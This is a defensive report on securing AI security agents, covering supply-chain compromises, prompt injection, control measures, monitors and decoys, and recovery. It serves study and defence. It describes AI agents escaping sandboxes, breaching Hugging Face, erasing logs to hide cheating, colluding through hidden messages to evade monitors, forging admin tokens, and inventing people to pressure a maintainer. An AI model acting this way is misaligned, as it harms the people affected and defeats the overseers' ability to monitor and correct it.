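Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. A sensor should do this automatically, for instance by going back to the previous rules if the computer crashes twice during startup. The owner of a language-model agent should keep each tested combination of model, instructions, tools and settings, because an old model may behave differently with new tools. Some machines reject old signed versions for security reasons, but they will accept the old content if the vendor publishes it as a new release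 with a higher version number.

### Signatures, hashes and pinned versions

A publisher signs a release by combining the file's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Pinning means configuring a system to accept only one version. Pinning to a hash of the content is stronger than pinning to a version number or tag, because the system will reject different content under the same name.

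The table compares how these checks and a one-day wait before installing anything new would have worked in each attack, assuming the user had pinned a clean copy before the attack.

| Malicious release | Checking the signature | Pinning the content's hash | Waiting a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4, from the official release system | Probably no help | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it |
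| Old trivy-action tags, moved to new code | Only if users required signed code | Would have stopped it, except with some older pins | No help if the wait depends on the version's date |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, uploaded with stolen credentials | Would probably have stopped them | Would have stopped them | Would have stopped them |
| Checkmarx's compromised GitHub Actions | Only if users required signed code | Would have stopped them | No help where attackers moved old tags |
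| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, uploaded directly to PyPI | Would have helped if LiteLLM had signed its packages | Would have stopped them | Would have stopped them |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, from the official release system | No help | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it |

Signatures help when an attacker has stolen the password to a download site but can't reach the publisher's signing system. They failed in October because, as LiteLLM later said, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. The advisory's list of malicious Trivy files also includes a signature for version 0.69.4. In November LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key, which gives attackers one less thing to steal. But if attackers control the release system, users will still see a valid signature.

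A published hash has a similar weakness if it appears next to the download, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash too. A hash from a separate source is more useful. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared its earlier releases with the public source code and listed the hashes of those that matched. The same comparison would have exposed the two malicious packages, since their code wasn't in the public repository.

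Pinning to a hash worked best in these cases. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that customers who used its official packaged image in March were not affected because the image had pinned components. But pinning a component doesn't necessarily pin the other components it fetches. Companies that had pinned trivy-action to a version from before 9 April 2025 ran a clean copy of that script, but it fetched the malicious setup-trivy by its tag.

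GitHub also lets projects mark releases as immutable, which is meant to prevent later changes. According to the advisory, this feature protected 0.35.0, the only trivy-action tag the attackers did not change. Aqua Security's technical account gives another explanation, that the tag already pointed to the code the attackers were copying, so changing it might have drawn attention. Aqua also found the "Immutable" badge next to the malicious tags, so a hash is safer to rely on than the badge.

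A one-day wait would have avoided every malicious release in the table that had a new version number, because the longest of these stayed up for about ten hours. But waiting would have worked only because others installed the releases sooner and discovered the problem. If everyone waited a day, discovery would depend on researchers who examine new releases during that time. A one-day wait would have done little against the SolarWinds attackers, whose malicious updates went unnoticed for months in 2020.

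None of these checks would have prevented the thefts that began each attack. To prevent those, the Trivy team would have had to revoke every old credential at once, and LiteLLM a key it already knew was public. The checks also wouldn't have reduced what the malware found on each machine. If LiteLLM had run its scan on a computer that held no publishing passwords, the compromised scanner could not have stolen them.

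### Knowing which components an agent contains

An owner can't pin or replace a component they don't know about. LiteLLM, which was compromised in March, warned that some people had installed the malware without choosing to, because another program, such as an agent framework, had included it. A company that knows what software it runs can check it against the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign*, which lists the affected versions of Trivy, LiteLLM and Checkmarx's tools.

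A component inventory records every part of a system with its version, hash and source. For a defensive agent, it should include the model, any fine-tuning, the instructions, each tool, the libraries those tools use, and the gateway. It should also record which credentials each part can reach, so that the owner knows at once which ones to replace if that part is compromised. CERT-EU recommends an inventory of everything used in build systems.

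An inventory of which software versions run on which machines can shorten an attack. The European Commission's key was stolen on the day the malicious version of Trivy appeared, and Aqua Security published guidance the next day. An organisation that could look up every machine running version 0.69.4 might have replaced its keys on 20 March, four days before the Commission's first alerts. The key would still have been stolen, but replacing it that day could have prevented much of what followed.

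Inventories are less informative about models. An entry can name the base model and give the hash of its file, but it rarely describes the training data in enough detail for anyone to check it for poisoned documents. If the provider runs the model, the customer may have only a product name, and the provider may change the model without changing the name.

### Testing again after a change

The CrowdStrike file failed partly because the company treated a test from March as evidence about a file it wrote in July. Owners of AI agents can easily make the same mistake, because a test result applies only to the tested combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. Shah found that models differ greatly in how they handle planted commands, so replacing an agent's model can undo years of careful work, even if the new model scores better on every general benchmark.

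The tests that the owner has to run depend on what changed. A new model needs the full set, which covers ordinary cases with known answers, attacks that the old model recognised, and logs with planted messages. A new version of a tool may return text in a different format, which could let outsiders write into a field that the model previously treated as trusted. When the agent gets a new permission, its mistakes can do more damage, so an error rate that was acceptable when it only gave advice may now be too high.

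The number of test cases needed depends on the failure rate that the owner can accept. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Passing 300 tests therefore rules out rates above about 1%. Small differences between versions take more cases to detect. The owner needs about 1,050 cases for each version to tell reliably whether a new model has raised the failure rate from 5% to 8%. That is impractical for detection rules that change several times a day, so those need a short automatic test of every release, which CrowdStrike introduced after the outage.

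Functional tests of this kind wouldn't have caught the malicious Trivy script, because it ran the genuine scan and gave correct results. To catch it, the owner would have had to run it on an isolated machine with fake credentials and watch where it sent data. Traffic to an unfamiliar domain would have appeared within minutes. Version 0.69.4 was a little harder to study, because on developers' own computers it installed a second program that waited five minutes before contacting its controllers. A backdoor in a model can stay inactive much longer, until somebody supplies the trigger.

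## Limiting what a subverted agent can do

Tests can miss a dormant backdoor and filters can miss a planted message, so owners have to plan for an agent that an attacker already controls. The most dependable protection is to enforce limits on the agent's actions in software outside the model. That software applies the same rules to every request, whatever justification the model generates, so an attacker who subverts the model still can't get an action that the rules forbid.

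*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests that designers estimate the danger by considering the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. It recommends "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", meaning rules in ordinary software that always give the same answer to the same request.

Writing the rules into the model's instructions is a poor substitute for enforcing them outside the model. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) gave two models 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC and asked for response plans. The policy required approval before isolating or restoring a machine. With the policy in the prompt, the share of plans that violated it fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fixed program that checked the finished plans removed all 466 unapproved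 actions, of which 431 were restorations and 35 were isolations.

The program was bound to succeed by that measure, because it deleted every action that lacked approval. Its approvals also came from the analysts' recorded work on the same incidents, which probably explains why it removed nothing useful. A live system has to approve or reject actions before anyone knows what the analysts would have done.

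### One request to isolate a server

Suppose an agent asks to isolate the server that runs a company's booking website. The software outside the model first checks the agent's identity, using a key unique to that agent. This stops an impostor, but a subverted agent passes because it still holds its key.

The software then compares the requested action with a list of permitted actions. The list includes isolating a machine but not wiping one, so the software would refuse a hijacked agent's request to wipe the server. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a 2026 reference design, describes such rules as fixed policies that a separate program evaluates. Next, the software checks the target against a list of machines the agent may isolate, which includes the booking server but not the company's login servers.

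A rate limit caps the total damage. With a limit of five isolations an hour, an attacker who controls the agent for an eight-hour night can isolate 40 machines, whereas without one they might isolate all 10,000 within minutes. But an attacker could use up the limit by provoking five isolations of unimportant laptops before moving to the real target, so requests over the limit should go directly to an analyst.

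The software also looks up whether the action is reversible. Isolation is, and the software sets it to expire after four hours, but the rules still require approval because customers would lose the booking site. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a similar design, which ranks containment options by company policy and business impact and sends high-risk ones to a person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

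If the analyst approves, the software obtains a credential for this one action and sends the command to the EDR system. It then checks that the server has stopped communicating. Finally, it records the request, the result of each check and the analyst's name in a log that the agent can't change.

The software has to repeat these checks for every request, because an attacker can exploit permission it granted earlier and never rechecked. Even then, an attacker whose planted message fools both the agent and the analyst can take the booking site offline for up to four hours, but can't wipe the server or touch a machine outside the list.

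### PocketAgents and the limits of a valid report

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, built a small system of this kind and tested it against a simulated attack. Each agent consists of three files: a manifest that lists the actions it may request, its instructions, and facts about the network. The agent can search the logs a limited number of times and must then submit a typed report, a form whose fields include the target and whether the agent has confirmed an attack. Ordinary software rejects any report that lacks a required field or requests an unlisted action. In the tests, the only listed action was a network block.

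The attack imitated DarkSide, the ransomware used against the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021. One agent looked for malware contacting its controllers, and another looked for stolen data leaving the network. Each agent ran three times on each of three models.

| Model | Blocked and contained the attack | Report failed validation | Chose no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
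| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All 18 trials | 13 | 4 | 1 |

In the 13 successful trials, the block came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt, and the attack never got past the first machine. In the other five, it infected seven machines and took four files.

Thirteen successes in 18 trials is 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 90% if the trials are independent. Barbieri and colleagues say their counts don't support confidence intervals, because they repeated a single attack scenario. The uncertainty about other attacks is therefore even wider. They excluded 18 other runs in which the model's provider rejected the request because of an outdated model name or an unsupported setting. Excluding them makes sense when comparing models, but a defender that can't reach its model won't stop an attack either.

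All four validation failures occurred because the model wrote an analysis but no final report. In one, Haiku had written eight earlier reports and omitted only the last. The system ignores earlier reports so that it doesn't act on a conclusion the model has since dropped, but in this case that rule let the attack run to completion. An attacker who can make the agent write a malformed report can use the same rule to disable the defence. A deployed system should immediately alert an analyst when a final report is missing or malformed.

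Validation also can't establish that the agent has chosen the right target. In one trial, the malware's controller and a harmless monitoring service used the same network address on different ports. The agent correctly blocked only the malware's port. If it had reported the monitoring service's port instead, the report would have passed both live checks and the monitoring would have been cut off. The researchers did check that the target appeared in the evidence, but only after each run. Checking this during the run would help, but an attacker who can write to the logs can make an innocent machine appear in the evidence. The researchers didn't test prompt injection or harmless traffic, so the results don't show how often the agents would block something legitimate.

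*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a case where an allowed action reached the wrong machine. An agent leading an incident response contained the wrong VPN gateway, a machine staff use to connect remotely. A second agent identified the right one and objected. The lead refused to change the target, and the final record still named the wrong gateway.

### Short-lived credentials and separate identities

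A credential can be limited to one action on one machine for five minutes. The LiteLLM attacker used a master key 136 days after a developer accidentally published it, and a five-minute credential would have expired by then. The allied agencies recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them.

If an agent needs a five-minute credential 12 times a day, it holds a working one for 60 minutes, about 4% of the day. A thief who copies everything at a random moment will probably get no working credential. But an intruder who stays on the machine has to wait only about two hours for the next one, and a subverted agent can still request credentials itself. Expiry therefore protects better against theft than against subversion. The service that issues the credentials also becomes a valuable target and needs strong protection.

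The agencies also recommend separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, which extends the split between reading and acting to the agents' accounts. The reader's account can't change anything, and the actuator's can't open raw emails or web requests. If two models share one account, an attacker who takes over the process that reads the logs can also isolate machines.

A hijacked reader can still send the actuator a false finding. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a more privileged program to act for them. In the agencies' example, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, although the insider has no right to delete them. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and holding any deletion request until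 a person reviews it.

One proposal would require several agents to agree before any action of moderate risk. This would catch random errors, but a single planted sentence may mislead all the agents if they are copies of the same model. An independent check should use a different kind of software or a different kind of evidence, such as the maintenance calendar.

### Protected assets and sandboxes

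Some systems should stay off limits to the agent whatever it finds. These would typically include login servers, backups, the log archive, industrial safety controls, and the software that limits the agent. If the agent could change that software, it could remove every other restriction.

The list of protected machines has to cover indirect effects too. An agent barred from touching a hospital's medical devices could still cut them off by isolating a network switch they depend on. An attacker who learns which machines are protected may also hide on one of them, since the agent can't isolate it, so those machines need people who can respond quickly.

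A sandbox is the usual limit on programs that the agent runs itself, such as a suspicious script. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment, which is one reason not to rely on a sandbox alone. The AI Now Institute also cites two vulnerabilities in Claude Code's sandbox that were disclosed in 2026. It argues that attackers could follow an attack like Friendly Fire by escaping the sandbox.

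A sandbox still makes an attacker find and exploit another flaw. The owner can make an escape less useful to the attacker by putting the sandbox on a separate computer with no credentials and no connection to the internal network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs its own configuration. A sandbox also does not stop the agent from sending a wrong command through a tool it is supposed to use, so the checks on isolation requests remain necessary.

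### How much human approval adds

Requiring a person to approve each risky action is a weak safeguard, judging by the best available measurement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who supervised a coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

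The automated check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers rejected only six of those. Requiring both to approve a command would therefore have raised the share stopped only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval. The testers were also working on practice projects where a mistake would have no consequences for them. SOC analysts protecting their own network would probably be more careful. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of such requests. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to working systems.

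The automated check is itself a model and can fail. In a separate evaluation, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 with the check turned on. But Friendly Fire fooled Sonnet 5, among other models, in the same mode. The 720 attempts used attacks developed against an older model, so they don't show how well attacks adapted to Sonnet 5 would work.

Asking people to approve an agent's actions protects them less when the request doesn't explain what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 cases, and the request didn't explain the command's effect in 31. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing people whether they can undo an action and asking for extra confirmation if they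 can't. It also describes an interviewee whose agent responded to several refusals by trying another way.

People also tend to postpone decisions they could make in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background, some of whom wrote standing rules for an agent by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The agent then carried out 148 actions beyond what they had requested, 133 of which they had personally approved. Security staff may choose better, but an administrator who chooses "ask" for everything creates the same stream of approval requests.

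Attackers can exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries. In a SOC, a flood of convincing false alarms would wear reviewers down.

Owners should therefore treat reviewers' attention as limited. If an agent proposes 200 actions a day and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes ten hours. If fixed rules settle 180 of them, the other 20 take one hour. Choosing those 20 requires judgement, since the reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI. Reviewers who practise investigating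 alerts themselves are more likely to notice when an agent's explanation is wrong.

### A ladder of authority

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and sorted agents into four levels of autonomy. It found that defensive agents need human approval more often than offensive ones. The table adapts the survey's levels to network defence and adds controls for each one.

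| Level | What the agent may do | What it could do if subverted | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Advice | Read telemetry and report | Hide an intrusion or leak what it reads | Read-only account, permitted destinations, checks on a sample of closed cases |
| 1. Prepared actions | Draft commands for a person to run | Get a harmful command past a tired analyst | Few requests, each showing the target, the effect and how to undo it |
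| 2. Bounded action | Isolate ordinary machines for a few hours, with approval for anything else | Disrupt machines up to the rate limit | Permitted actions and targets, short-lived credentials, automatic expiry |
| 3. Unsupervised action | Carry out a whole response by itself | Anything its credentials allow | All of the above except approval, plus tested backups and an off switch the agent can't reach |

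Even a Level 0 agent can do harm if it is subverted. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes more than a year of research inside a SOC and an agent built there that only helped with tickets. Analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. That suggests the agent was useful, but also that a false verdict from a subverted one might end up in the official record.

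An agent can be at different levels for different actions. A company might let it isolate laptops by itself, require approval before it isolates web servers, and accept only advice about login servers.

Before moving an agent to a higher level of autonomy, the owner can compare its proposals with analysts' decisions. Even a long run of correct proposals is weak evidence that the agent would withstand an attack designed to mislead it, so the owner should also consider whether the organisation could survive the worst the agent could do at the next level. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concluded that the evidence doesn't yet support full autonomy in security-critical SOC work.

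### Whether to deploy these agents at all

AI Now thinks organisations shouldn't use agentic AI in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. Its best argument is that the available safeguards are inadequate even in combination. Better training can't make a model reliably separate instructions from data, sandboxes have flaws, and "Human oversight is not enough" because hurried people approve too much. If people checked every action properly, the organisation would lose the automation it wanted. AI Now also objects to feeding an agent untrusted data if the agent's output informs security decisions, which would rule out even level 0.

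The governments' position in 2026 is less strict, though not entirely consistent. The allied agencies advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", widening their autonomy gradually, and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency. Read literally, this advice would rule out an agent that can isolate a company's servers. But in July the Australian Signals Directorate also called agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, provided that autonomy grows only as confidence and assurance do. The NCSC is closer to AI Now on the riskiest systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the agency's view that language models may be the wrong choice where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

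The United States is pushing for faster adoption. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the American cybersecurity agency CISA to establish or expand programmes for AI-enabled defensive tools within 30 days. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. The order neither limits what a defensive agent may do nor specifies when a person must approve its actions. It doesn't require autonomous agents either, so CISA can follow both the order and the cautious allied guidance it co-wrote. A separate memo that month pressed national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

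The best argument for faster adoption is the damage intruders can do before people respond. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* gives an average of 29 minutes and a record of 27 seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* reports an average of 34 minutes from another security company, ReliaQuest, which also saw data stolen within six minutes. Both companies sell faster response, which gives them a reason to emphasize attackers' speed, but their averages are similar.

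A rough model shows what waiting costs. If breakout times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 29 minutes, the chance that the intruder has moved on before a response at t minutes is:

1 − e^(−t/29)

The chance is about 3% after one minute, 40% after 15 and 87% after an hour. PocketAgents usually acted within about a minute of its first prompt, while an analyst with other alerts to handle could easily take 15. The model favours both defenders, because it counts the intruder's time from the break-in but the defender's only from the alert.

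AI Now questions whether AI has given attackers enough of an advantage to justify the risk. That objection has weakened since Mythos Preview found hundreds of flaws in Firefox. A stronger objection is that the need for speed is a reason to automate, but not necessarily with a language model. Fixed rules can isolate a laptop in seconds, and instructions written in a log can't override them. A language model is most useful when an attack doesn't match any rule, but there is little evidence yet of how reliable it is in those cases.

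The harm a mistake can do also differs between organisations. An office can let an agent isolate a laptop immediately and have an analyst review the decision within the hour, because if the agent is wrong, one employee loses some time. In a power station or an intensive care unit, isolating a device could itself injure someone. AI Now's advice is much more persuasive there, at least for any agent that can act without approval.

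## Detecting a compromised defender and restoring protection

A compromised defender may not report the attack on itself, so its owner needs evidence from other sources. Ordinary audit logs may not be enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that a compromised agent acts under a trusted identity, so its logged actions look legitimate.

### Evidence from outside the agent

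The log kept by the software that checks the agent's requests is harder to falsify if each entry includes a hash of the previous one, because editing or deleting an entry then breaks the chain. OpenAI's technical report on the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 describes models that tried to hide cheating by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs.

The owner can compare this log with the EDR system's own count of alerts. If the EDR system raised 1,000 alerts yesterday and the agent's reports cover 998, someone should look at the other two. Counting reveals alerts that the agent dropped, but not alerts that it wrongly closed as harmless.

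OpenAI also has a monitor that reads its models' written reasoning, and estimates that the monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the models wrote openly about their attempts to deceive. The monitor would probably be less useful if a planted message had misled a defensive agent with a false explanation, since the agent would believe it and its reasoning would look sincere.

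### How the AI Security Institute noticed its agents

General network monitoring exposed misbehaving agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had run a cyber challenge 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. On 28 July 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

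They eventually found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

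These agents were trying to complete their task, and nobody had subverted them. But the owner of a subverted defender would need the same kind of detection, by a system that the agent neither ran nor reported to. Detection came late in this case. The activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live. The agent had also used Tor, which is unusual enough to attract attention.

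McKerchar writes in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* that the Hugging Face intrusion was loud and existing detections caught it, so he is more concerned about whether AI attackers can learn to stay quiet. Staying quiet would be easier for a subverted defender than for most intruders, because its owner expects it to contact many machines. The network monitor should have its own list of the defender's normal destinations and data volumes, and raise an alert about anything else.

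Someone also has to act on the alert. Hugging Face credits AI-assisted triage with connecting the signs of the intrusion. However, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the alerts' priority wasn't raised as it should have been, so nobody understood the full extent of the attack while it was running. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

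### Decoy credentials and test attacks

A decoy credential is a password or key that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it suggests a thief. In April 2025 an attacker exploited a flawed automated workflow at Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, and obtained some of the company's tokens. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) explains that decoys revealed the attacker's activity.

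Suppose an agent can reach 20 real credentials and five decoys. A thief who tries three at random has about a 50% chance of using at least one decoy and setting off the alarm (1 − 20/25 × 19/24 × 18/23), and one who tries all 25 is certain to set it off.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) puts decoy credentials into the text that the model reads and keeps the real ones in the software that runs its tools. If a decoy appears in the model's answer, the owner knows that the model is revealing secrets. The paper doesn't cover credentials that leave through tool calls, which is a serious gap for a defensive agent because it acts mainly through tools. An alarm on any attempt to log in with a decoy would help to close this gap.

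Decoys may be less effective against AI attackers. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognise decoy machines and avoid them. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies have compared decoys with equally strong protection without them. A subverted defender may already know which machines are decoys, if its owner gave it a list to help it interpret alerts. The owner should keep some decoys off every list that the defender can read.

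Britain's NCSC found that 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise their decoys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. But the NCSC also found evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company uses decoys. An owner can announce that it has decoys but keep their locations secret. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports a concern that decoys create a false sense of security, and an untouched decoy is indeed only weak evidence that no intruder is present.

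The owner can also run a harmless imitation of a known attack and see whether the agent reports it. Suppose a healthy agent misses 10% of these tests, and the owner runs one an hour and raises an alarm after three misses in a row. An agent that has stopped reporting attacks will set off the alarm within about three hours, while a healthy one will set it off by chance about once every 46 days.

These tests are better at detecting an agent that misses attacks in general than one that misses only specific attacks. An agent that ignores only traffic from the attacker's own server can pass every test. The allied agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. The tests should therefore look like real attacks and run at irregular times, and the agent should have no access to the schedule.

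### Using one defender to check another

A second defensive agent can review the first one's decisions, but its value depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each misses a fraction p of compromises and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss one is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two agents each miss 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both miss the same case 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%, and the second agent catches less than half of what the first misses.

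Two agents built on the same model will probably make highly correlated errors, since one planted sentence can mislead both. A less accurate checker of a different kind can be more useful than a second copy. If the first agent misses 10% of compromises, adding a checker that misses half of them but errs independently lowers the joint miss rate to 5%. This is slightly lower than the rate with a second copy that also misses 10% and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first agent's.

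Buying the second model from another company doesn't guarantee that the two agents will make independent errors. The Friendly Fire attack, written for one of Anthropic's models, also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Owners can estimate how correlated the agents' errors are by giving both the same test attacks. If each agent misses 10% of 400 attacks, both should miss about four of the same attacks if their errors are independent, and about 22 if the correlation is 0.5. The correlation could still be much higher than in the tests when an attacker designs a message to fool both agents.

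### What ORBIT found about compromised agents

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one model can supervise others. Several agents based on GPT-5.4 fixed bugs in shared code, while one compromised agent, or two working together, secretly tried to insert vulnerabilities. The monitor was GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model that judged each action separately. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in 50 tasks.

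| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security instructions in the prompt | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that judges each action | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian that also considers earlier actions | 12% | 34% |
| Separate model that summarises tool results | 48% | 24% |

The monitor was very effective against one compromised agent, even though it was a weaker model than the one it supervised. No defence made a measurable difference against two colluding agents. Each agent's actions looked harmless on their own, so the monitor blocked almost nothing.

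Collusion also happens outside such experiments. The OpenAI models that later reached Hugging Face had used a shared package server as a message board, and at one stage wrote messages in folder names. In a SOC, one subverted agent might exempt a folder from scanning and another might later allow a program to run from it. A monitor could accept both actions, so the owner also needs to check their combined result, for instance by comparing all current exemptions with an approved list daily.

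The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, though the agents found other ways to finish. Raising its threshold cut the number of wrongly blocked actions from 27 to 3, but attacks by one compromised agent then succeeded 30% of the time instead of 12%. Hagag and colleagues used attacks that didn't adapt to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Retrying after a wrongly blocked action is also less acceptable in network defence, where a delay in isolating a compromised machine may give an intruder time to spread.

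### Deciding whether to stop the agent

After an alarm, the owner has to choose between leaving a possibly subverted agent in charge and running without it. Let c be the probability that the agent really is compromised. Let S be the expected loss from leaving a compromised agent in charge during the investigation, and N the expected loss from stopping it for that time. If a healthy agent would prevent all losses, stopping it is the better choice when:

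cS > N

If S is $1 million and N is $100,000, the owner should stop the agent once c exceeds 10%. A fallback that cuts N to $20,000 lowers the threshold to 2%. Preparing a fallback therefore lets the owner stop the agent on much weaker evidence.

Attackers can exploit this by causing an alarm deliberately, for example by using a decoy credential they have recognised or planting text that makes a healthy agent behave strangely. N is then higher than usual, because they have an attack ready for when the agent stops. The owner should treat any such alarm as the possible start of an attack and have people watch the network more closely, whether or not the agent turns out to be compromised.

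A graded response reduces what attackers gain. One signal could suspend the agent's ability to make changes and limit its outgoing traffic, while still letting it read and report. A second, independent signal could trigger the agent's removal. Software outside the model has to enforce both steps.

OpenAI's first response was too lenient. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation but advised that it could continue. The agents had gained administrator access to the package server the day before, and OpenAI took the server offline only on 5 July, after it had crashed.

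OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is sensible for research, where a pause mainly delays the work. But if the same rule applied to a defensive agent, an attacker could shut it down by triggering a serious alert that takes longer than 30 minutes to disprove. The fallback therefore has to start automatically when the pause begins.

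Stopping the agent can also undo its earlier work. If it isolated five machines and the isolations expire after four hours, the machines may reconnect while responders are investigating the agent. Responders should extend the isolations until someone has reviewed them, except where an isolation is causing harm.

### Revoking credentials

The owner has to revoke every credential the agent held or could read, including any that appeared in its logs. Missing even one can leave attackers a way in, as the Trivy team found. In May 2026, Grafana Labs replaced many tokens after a supply-chain attack but missed one. Attackers used that token to enter its code repositories, through a workflow the company had first judged unaffected.

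Revoking existing credentials doesn't disable keys that can create new ones. On 19 July, agents from another internal OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server's cache. They used it to create a new administrator token.

Replacing a signing key invalidates every token signed with it, possibly including those of healthy sensors and other defenders. An attacker who provokes an emergency replacement could therefore disable much of the defence at once. The fallback should use credentials signed with a different key, which the agent has never been able to access.

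### Preserving evidence and reviewing the agent's work

Responders need copies of the agent's memory, instructions, prompts and logs before they rebuild anything. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, they can pause the machine and save its memory, which would be lost if they switched it off. OpenAI preserved the package server's storage when it took the server offline.

The copies may contain working credentials and the planted text that misled the agent, so responders should keep them where no running agent can reach them. Any model used to analyse them should be unable to change the network. The company relies on its fallback while people make the copies, so it should practise making them quickly.

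The review has to cover the actions the agent took and the alerts it suppressed. Responders can find the actions in the independent log, and can look for suppressed alerts by running the original telemetry through fixed rules and a different model. Earlier test attacks also help to date the compromise, since a correctly reported test suggests that the agent wasn't generally missing attacks at that time.

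If a defender handling 1,000 alerts a day was compromised for ten days, responders have 10,000 decisions to review, which would take 500 hours at three minutes each. If they check 300 at random and find no errors, up to about 1% of the decisions, or 100 alerts, could still be wrong. Since one wrongly closed alert may hide the whole intrusion, they should start with alerts about important servers and machines that the attacker is known to have touched.

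New alerts keep arriving during the review, and an attacker can add false alarms. Some analysts should therefore work only on current alerts, even if that slows the review.

### Rebuilding the agent and returning its authority

The owner should rebuild the agent from a model file, instructions and tools whose hashes match versions tested by the owner before the compromise. The owner should also restore the agent's memory from a copy saved before the earliest suspicious action, or start with an empty memory. If a planted log entry caused the problem, the old files may be unaltered, and the rebuilt agent will fail in the same way when it reads that entry. The owner then has to change how the agent handles such text before returning the agent to service.

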